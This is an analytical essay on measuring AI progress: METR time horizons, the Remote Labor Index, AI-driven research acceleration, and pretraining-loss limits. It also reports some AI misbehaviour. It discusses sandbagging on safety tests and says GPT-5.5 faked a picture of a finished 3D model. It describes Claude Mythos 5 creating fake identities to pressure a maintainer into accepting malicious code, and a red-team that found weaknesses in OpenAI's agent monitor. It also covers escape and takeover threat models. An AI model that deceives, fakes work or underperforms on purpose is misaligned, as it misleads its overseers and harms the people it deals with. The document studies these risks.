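| 12 minutes | 80% |
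| 1 hour | 50% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

A model with a one-hour horizon is therefore far from reliable on hour-long tasks. An employer who needed 99% reliability could trust it only with tasks of up to about 17 seconds, though this figure is rough because it comes from the end of the curve.

In March 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at reasoning, using tools and adapting to their mistakes. If they are right, the models were gaining agency as well as knowledge, and a list of solved tasks would not have shown this.

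### What the curve doesn't show

If an eight-hour task were eight one-hour tasks in a row, a model with a one-hour horizon and no ability to recover would succeed with probability 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. The curve gives 14%. One possible reason is that models recover from some of their mistakes. Another is that tasks of the same length differ, and a few of the eight-hour ones suit the model.

Success rates alone can't separate these explanations. A model that completes half of its attempts at one-hour tasks might solve half the tasks every time and never solve the others, or it might have a 50% chance on each task. If testers ran every task twice, the first model would succeed both times on 50% of the tasks and the second on 25%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues more generally that a time-horizon curve doesn't determine the risk of failure as a model works through a task, but repeated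 runs of the same task can. The difference matters to a user because retrying a failed task helps only with the second model.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with one in which success falls exponentially with the time a human needs, as in the calculation with eight tasks in a row. On Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, the two curves ranked the models nearly the same and gave similar horizons. So METR's curve can fit the data well without describing how models fail.

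### Whose time, and which tasks

The human times are uncertain. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make some real repairs to METR's own software. A repair that takes a contractor an hour might take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes, and a model's horizon would shrink by the same factor if METR timed maintainers instead.

In January 2026 METR expanded its set to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

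ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much this uncertainty matters. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because averaging only the successful attempts underestimates how long the task takes a typical professional. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

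If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, horizons of one, two and four hours become two, four and eight hours, and they still double at the same rate. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the trend. ErnestScribbler mentions that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't rule out. Their faster times would make the long tasks look too short, so recent models' true horizons would be further ahead of older models' than the chart shows.

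The doubling time is less stable when the tasks change. For models released since 2023, METR's expanded set of tasks cut it from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR prefers the new set but acknowledges that it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulties. Two months later METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

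A further problem is that going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like the same amount of progress on METR's chart as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this by reanalysing the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They let the data determine how difficulty relates to human time, rather than assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. They found that difficulty for AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere, so the first tenfold increase was much easier than the second. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

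This mostly affects how we read the chart for 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released less than a year later, had one of nearly an hour. Much of that increase was in a range where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Models since then have been on the steeper part of the curve, where another doubling means a real increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

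### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR estimated its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test has few tasks that the model fails.

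METR therefore added longer and harder tasks. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

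A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold when it doubles every seven months, the older rate. The two headline results are roughly consistent with the faster rate, since going from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months requires a doubling every four months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. At the current rate, they would reach it around September 2027.

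In January, Cotra, who works at METR, expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. After seeing Opus 4.6's result, she called that much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The 27 hours that METR reported is closer to her first forecast, but METR measured it on harder tasks, while her second guess was about tasks like the old ones. The result therefore doesn't show that she was wrong to change her forecast.

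The same update included tasks that a program can't score. In one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes these results from a report in MIT Technology Review. Models are improving on such tasks too, but from a lower level.

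Two other tests support the same conclusion. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which in each pair was better, counting the one that experienced researchers preferred as correct. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimate for another human researcher is 77%. With only 92 pairs, chance could easily move the model's score by five points, but it is unlikely to explain the whole 17-point gap between the model and the human estimate. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

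Training probably explains part of this pattern, since no computer can check whether a research question was worth asking, and people may not know for months or years. Epoch AI also found that AI progress sped up after reasoning models appeared in 2024, but it warned that the acceleration may not extend beyond areas such as programming and mathematics, because results are harder to check elsewhere.

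A job that mixes the two kinds of work can look nearly automated when it isn't. Designing an AI evaluation involves writing the code, running the models, analysing the scores and making the charts, all of which a current model can do. It also involves deciding what is worth testing. That decision would be only one entry among many on a list of tasks, but if it is made badly, the other work is wasted.

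### Tests and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Each comes with complete instructions and a scoring program, and requires little knowledge of a larger project. To see how this affects results, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they were improving about as fast on both, with no sign of a plateau.

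Even the messier tasks were test items. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often mean to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. To judge that claim, we need to know how models do on work that somebody wanted done.

AI companies have started to publish such figures about themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. In November, OpenAI published success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but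 failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

Using the OpenAI figures and similar ones from Google, Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He calculates that the horizon at 80% success is only about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google, while benchmarks imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

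The gap is real, but the ratio of horizons exaggerates it. On the curve that Kwa and colleagues fitted, a model with an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours (33 times 12 minutes) would complete about 89% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks around that length, about half the predicted rate. Because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, halving the success rate shortens the horizon by much more than half.

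Naam also gets his benchmark figures by converting scores on Epoch's index into horizons, rather than from METR's own measurements. Researchers sometimes give an agent a task that turns out to be impossible, which lowers its success rate at every task length. Naam discusses these objections and thinks his conclusion still holds. He is right at least that a 27-hour horizon does not mean 27 hours of ordinary work.

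OpenAI's figures also suggest that task length matters less in real work than in METR's tests. On the earlier curve, agents with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes should complete 28% of three-hour tasks, but they completed 46%. The difference between 79% on one kind of work and 25% on another suggests that the type of task matters a great deal, even within a single company's research.

### The Remote Labor Index

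Freelance work is a useful test because somebody has already specified each project, paid for it and accepted a result. In October 2025, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index from such projects. The index, described in 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), contains 240 projects by freelancers on the website Upwork, in 23 fields that include architecture, video animation, audio production, data analysis and web applications. The projects were worth more than $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. Half of them took a professional longer than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours.

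An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The score is the share of projects that meet this standard.

| Date | Best system | Accepted projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
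| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In 13 months, the best score has risen from 6 of 240 projects to the equivalent of about 99.

Part of the improvement by July came from how the testers ran the models. They added a second agent that played a demanding client, checking the files against the brief and sending the work back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety credits this loop with turning extra spending into better work. This fits the conference example, where catching mistakes greatly raised the success rate. But Fable 5's lead over the other models is partly due to its larger budget, which was up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others.

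The fake client improved the work, but AI judges were not good enough to score it. When the center tried using AI judges in place of people, they overestimated GPT-5.5's score by a factor of nearly three. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a faked picture of the finished object, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model and examining its shape. An error-correcting loop has the same limit, because an agent can't fix faults that its checker misses.

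The time these projects took people was a poor guide to how hard they were for AI, which makes it difficult to extend METR's results to other work. A web application that takes a programmer a week may be easier for a model than an animation that takes an artist an afternoon. On the March 2025 curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete about two-thirds of tasks that take 11.5 hours, but no model has had even half of these projects accepted.

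The index counts a project only if its parts work together, which a list of skills would not measure. A client who orders an animated advertisement has no use for a good script with unusable sound. But the score is still a count of tasks, out of 240 projects, and an accepted logo adds as much to it as an accepted building plan. The index is also limited to the kinds of project that Upwork's customers order. If they had ordered more web applications and fewer animations, the same model might have scored much higher. METR's horizon depends on selection too, since its curve comes from a tally of successes and failures on tasks that METR chose partly because a program could score them.

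### From projects to jobs

Cotra takes seriously the idea that models able to complete projects of a few days could do a job of any length by doing one project after another. Debugging one failing test is an hour's work that several people couldn't usefully divide, but a project of several months is usually a bundle of smaller ones. She compares such a project to a school arithmetic test with a hundred questions, which takes a long time but consists of a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. If all long work were like this, models that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, with some models dividing up the work and others carrying it out.

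She expects this to work for many software projects, but probably not completely, because dividing the work is itself difficult. It might take two months to split a six-month project into pieces that people could do without knowing anything about the whole. METR's colleagues have also discussed measuring a project by how long a large team would take to finish it, since a year of work that a hundred people could finish in a week is probably easier than a year of work that nobody can divide.

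Errors accumulate across the parts of a project as well as within each part. Suppose a managing model divides a project into 100 parts, and other models complete 90% of them correctly. With no checking, the chance that every part is right is about 1 in 38,000. If the managing model detects 95% of the faulty parts and has them redone, the chance rises to 57%, assuming it chose the right 100 parts to begin with.

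Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which often can't be divided so neatly. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to get AI to do his job, and it failed at every task he gave it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger attempt that October, with regular tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background themselves and meet the standards Epoch applies to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each averaging 65% on Epoch's marking scheme.

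That is a big improvement in eight months, but earning 65% of the marks doesn't mean doing 65% of the job. A chart with the right data and the wrong labels might earn most of the marks, but Epoch couldn't publish it until someone found and fixed the mistake, which can take nearly as long as making the chart. This helps explain how the newer models that Hong tested in November could lead Epoch's index and still fall short of its standard for an employee.

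Epoch's tasks are a selection too, drawn from the work of one small research group that had already decided each of them needed doing. The group's employees are also expected to notice problems that no one has yet turned into a task, such as a published chart that has gone out of date or a planned project that is no longer worth the money.

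## What task counts say about risk

A model that falls short of Epoch's standard for an employee could still be dangerous, because serious harm may require only a few skills. People use task counts to support four claims about risk, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What a task count can contribute | What else we need to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model has a particular dangerous ability | Results on the tasks involved | Who has access, who wants to misuse it, how good the defences are |
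| AI is speeding up AI research | Which parts of the research AI does | How long the other parts take, and how much computing power they need |
| AI could escape human control | Whether models have the skills to do it | What models try to do, and what would stop them |
| General AI is near | How much one system can already do | What remains, and how fast it is shrinking |

### A particular dangerous ability

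In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations, citing a leap in hacking ability. The organizations were given access so that they could secure their own software, in a programme named Project Glasswing. That June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump, about seven months ahead of trend, in the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

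Finding a software flaw and exploiting it would be two entries in a tally of hacking skills, but which one matters more depends on what attackers can already do. Suppose that stealing a company's files takes five steps: find a flaw, exploit it, reach the right machine, copy the files and avoid detection. One model has 95 of the 100 skills on some list, including every step except the exploit, so it is of limited use to a criminal who can't write exploits. Another model has only 60, but they include all five steps, so it could carry out the whole theft. If the first model then learns to write exploits, its count rises only from 95 to 96, but it can now commit the theft too.

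A short list of the right tasks is therefore good evidence for this claim if the tasks are realistic. It is much weaker evidence that anyone will be harmed. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, the model's abilities and any count of them stayed the same, but fewer people could use it for attacks. The companies in Project Glasswing could also use the same abilities to decide which flaws to fix first.

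### Failing and passing safety tests

When developers test new models for dangerous abilities, the most reassuring result is often that a model fails an easy task. A model that can't fix a simple bug can't run an AI research programme by itself, but one that can fix it may still lack other abilities the programme requires.

Suppose we initially think there is a 10% chance that a new model could automate AI research. A model with that ability would pass a set of easy coding tasks 98% of the time, and a model without it would pass 40% of the time. With these invented figures, Bayes' rule gives:

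| Result on the easy tasks | Likelihood ratio for the dangerous ability | Probability of the dangerous ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fail | 1/30 | 0.4% |
| Pass | 2.5 | 21% |

A model that fails the task almost certainly lacks the dangerous ability, and a model that passes probably lacks it too. Suppose that models improve until those without the ability pass 95% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that a model has the ability only from 10% to 10.3%. Because models now rarely fail, the developer has lost its best evidence of safety, but it has gained almost no evidence of danger.

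A failure is also reassuring only if the model performed as well as it can. Some models might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If a dangerous model would do this one time in five, the probability that a model is dangerous after it fails is 3.8%, about ten times the earlier figure. A poor harness can also make a capable model fail, as the early scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, relying partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate because the survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because its own tests had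 since shown the model's limits and nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research.

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate by August. Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, but it lowered its confidence in this judgement because of the saturation. Anthropic had lost some of its grounds for saying that its models weren't dangerous, although it had not found that they were.

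METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The private version of the report was less confident than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The evidence is too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so a company needs to decide beforehand what it will do when it can't tell which side of a threshold it is on.

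### Amdahl's law

The share of AI research that AI does is the task count most directly tied to risk. If AI speeds up AI research, other abilities, including dangerous ones, will arrive sooner, and people will have less time to prepare for them. Benchmarks are a poor way to measure this speedup. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data, AI scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mentions this result but argues that only evidence from inside AI companies can show how much AI is speeding up its own development.

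A high share of automated work can have a surprisingly small effect on the pace of the whole. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out for computers with several processors, gives the overall speed-up S:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, and AI does 90 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 9 days and the rest still takes 10, so the project takes 19 days and is about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the remaining 10 days would limit the speed-up to a factor of ten.

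| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that part is 10 times faster | If it is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | None |

The last row differs from the row above by only one percentage point, but it has no upper limit. When AI is very fast, the few tasks that people still do determine the pace, so it matters a great deal which tasks those are.

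The law also shows how two accurate counts of the same work can disagree. AI now does 90% of the original work, but people's part takes 10 of the new project's 19 days, so AI's share measured by time is only 47%.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produces so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the bottleneck, which the company called a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

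### From eight times the code to faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, tried to estimate what this implies about research as a whole.

He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If every unit of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law would apply exactly, and coding tools could at most double output. Code output could at most double too. It rose eightfold, so the proportions must have changed: researchers do more of whatever has become cheap, such as running extra experiments. Kwa therefore used a standard economic formula that allows for this:

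research output = (code output)^β × (other output)^(1−β)

With β = 0.5 and no change in the other work, an eightfold increase in code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. This figure hardly changes when Kwa varies how easily one kind of work can replace the other.

The code itself is a bigger source of uncertainty. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the same functions now take 1.83 times as many lines, the real increase in code is only 4.4-fold, and the formula gives 2.1. People also ask AI for programs that they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

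Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, which need computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. On this rule, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would speed up progress by a factor of 1.8. The eightfold increase in code therefore leads to an estimated speed-up of less than twofold, and each step in the estimate depends on an assumption that nobody has tested well.

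### Anthropic's measurements and METR's

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic proposed that AI companies publish three measurements: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic gave its own figures for them and planned to have outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures.

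The first measurement counts automated tasks as a share of AI research. METR instead investigated the pace of progress. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this at Anthropic. They studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews, but did not try the unreleased models.

METR published its assessment on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main estimates:

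- Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.
- On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. METR called this a guess, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

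If the 80% refers to the extra pace, then without AI's help Anthropic's models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before, and with it they improved twice as fast.

The index is the weakest part of this evidence. Brinsa notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 (nearly a tripling), depending on how difficulty is assumed to be distributed across tasks, and that METR found most of these alternatives fitted about equally well. This is the problem with comparing distances on such an index. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR did not rely on the index alone, but most of its other evidence is not public.

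METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. That may be true, but readers have to take METR's word for the most important steps. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the analysis behind that conclusion is missing. We would most want to know about the bottlenecks because, under Amdahl's law, they limit the overall speedup. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, although the allocation of computing power was one of its own three measurements.

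The share of research that AI does and the pace of progress can change independently. A company could give AI another tenth of its tasks and still wait just as long for its training runs. It could also make faster progress by hiring better people. The share is still a useful early indicator, because AI has to take over tasks before it can speed up research as a whole. By Amdahl's law, doubling the pace requires AI to speed up at least half of the original work.

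Researchers' own impressions are a third measure, and they give much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a survey of engineers and researchers that spring, METR (2026) had found that people reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to twofold gain in the value of their work. Such a gap could arise if much of the faster work wasn't worth doing before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition, under which a fourfold gain should be as useful to the company as having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour without AI.

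The 12-fold figure is not absurd, though. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Part of that progress comes from training compute, so algorithms would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. Better algorithms come from experiments as well as labour, so labour would have to speed up by roughly the square of that, four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, which brings her estimate to about ten. Under the rule that Kwa cites, the same doubling requires a labour speed-up of only 3.5. Reasonable models therefore differ by about a factor of three on the labour speed-up required.

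Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it already has. Whether it has may depend on the baseline, because METR compared the past year with a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. A faster baseline would make the acceleration look smaller.

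### Escaping human control

To escape human control, AI would need the skills, a reason to use them and a chance to do so, and a task count is evidence only about the skills. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models, uses these three categories. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* lists them as "means", "motive" and "opportunity".

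A model's choices are evidence about its motives. Bot Mutiny reports that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. A hacking benchmark would have measured whether the model could write the code, but not whether it would deceive a stranger to get the code accepted. A model's opportunity to do harm depends on safeguards. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this.

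The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the conditions more formally in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He was concerned with systems that have three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as hacking, persuasion, engineering and military strategy.
- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
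- **Strategic awareness.** Their model of the world includes what they could do with power over people and their surroundings.

The first property is a very selective kind of task count. Adding a thousand tasks such as reading electrocardiograms would not affect it. The other two properties exclude systems with little agency, such as card fraud detectors.

Carlsmith then estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070, multiplying the probabilities of six steps. He gave 65% to people being able to build the systems at reasonable cost, 80% to strong incentives to do so, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive, 65% to some of them seeking power in damaging ways, 40% to this disempowering humanity, and 95% to that being a catastrophe. The product is about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than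 10%. Suppose a long list of AI's achievements convinced us that the first step was certain. The product would rise only to 8%, because the list does little to settle the other five. (The steps may share causes, in which case we would have to revise several of them together.)

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) similarly distinguish capability from power in *AI as Normal Technology*. By power they mean a system's ability to change the world outside it. They argue that a capable system doesn't automatically acquire power, and that people can keep control through ordinary means such as limited permissions, monitoring and slow adoption in fields where mistakes are dangerous. They would rather limit what AI systems can affect than try to guarantee that their goals are good.

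This is a sound objection to inferring takeover risk from a task count alone. For example, an accounting model can't empty a bank account it has no access to. The objection is weaker for the skills on Carlsmith's list, because a model that is good enough at hacking or persuasion could obtain permissions that nobody meant to give it. Whether ordinary controls are enough depends on how strong these skills are relative to the defences, which is another reason to track the skills separately.

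In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler questioned whether a single powerful agent would be necessary. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of specialized services, such as designing circuits, translating or planning deliveries. One service would be developing new ones. Together they could do everything a general AI could do, without any one system having long-term goals.

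If Drexler is right, the thousand companies with a thousand programs could transform the economy or design weapons as well as a general AI could. A high task count would then be a reason to worry about some risks, including misuse and rapid disruption, but it would give little reason to fear a rogue agent. The industry has not developed quite as Drexler proposed. By 2026, AI companies were selling general models as agents, partly because customers want someone or something to coordinate the services. His argument is still a reason not to treat the absence of general AI as proof of safety.

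### Warning signs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no sign will persuade everyone at once that general AI is close. That would include the automation of any of the few tasks we might watch for instead, if the total count is a poor guide to danger.

Yudkowsky relied on a 1960s experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. He argued that people look calm while they check how others are reacting, so everyone sees other people looking calm. A fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected that no AI achievement would have this effect, because experts would still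 disagree about what it meant.

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed watching for "canaries" in *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization* (2020). These were warning signs, named after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. His examples included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that formulate their own learning problems. He thought people would still have ample time to design safeguards after one of these appeared.

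Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone (2021) turned the idea into a method in *Artificial Canaries*. Experts first name milestones that might lead to some major outcome, such as high-level machine intelligence. They then map the milestones, drawing an arrow from one to another wherever the first would make the second easier. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows are the best canaries, because reaching one of them could make many others easier to reach.

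Mapping the order of advances improves on a plain count, which gives a dead end and a crucial breakthrough the same weight. It also lets people agree on how to respond to advances before they happen. But the map comes from experts, who may have the order wrong, as Frey and Osborne did with dishwashers and mathematicians.

Events since then mostly support Yudkowsky on the narrow point. Driverless taxis operate in several cities, and a current model can set up a learning problem from a plain description, yet people who accept both facts still disagree about whether general AI is close. But selected warnings don't need to convince everyone. Anthropic's early warning threshold, for example, only has to bind Anthropic. However, the threshold is so vague that METR and the company could look at much of the same evidence and still not be sure whether it had been crossed.

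### Limits based on pretraining loss

Another option is to stop choosing tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI companies should track how well their models predict text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in November.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is:

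loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time.

Pachocki reasons that most surprising new abilities have come from better prediction, so the loss could be an early sign of abilities that no one has thought to test for. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's measure, though he doesn't know which ones. He proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as replacing today's monitors, which read a model's written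 reasoning.

The data gave the proposal some urgency. OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on text from its own codebase that it kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

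Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the same curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Models became far more useful in those years, mainly through training after pretraining, and loss doesn't capture that gain. Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A limit can be useful without such a prediction, but whoever sets it is guessing how dangerous models are on either side of it.

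Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes them.

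The most important is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI. The gap is larger among OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was the more capable model by 12 points.

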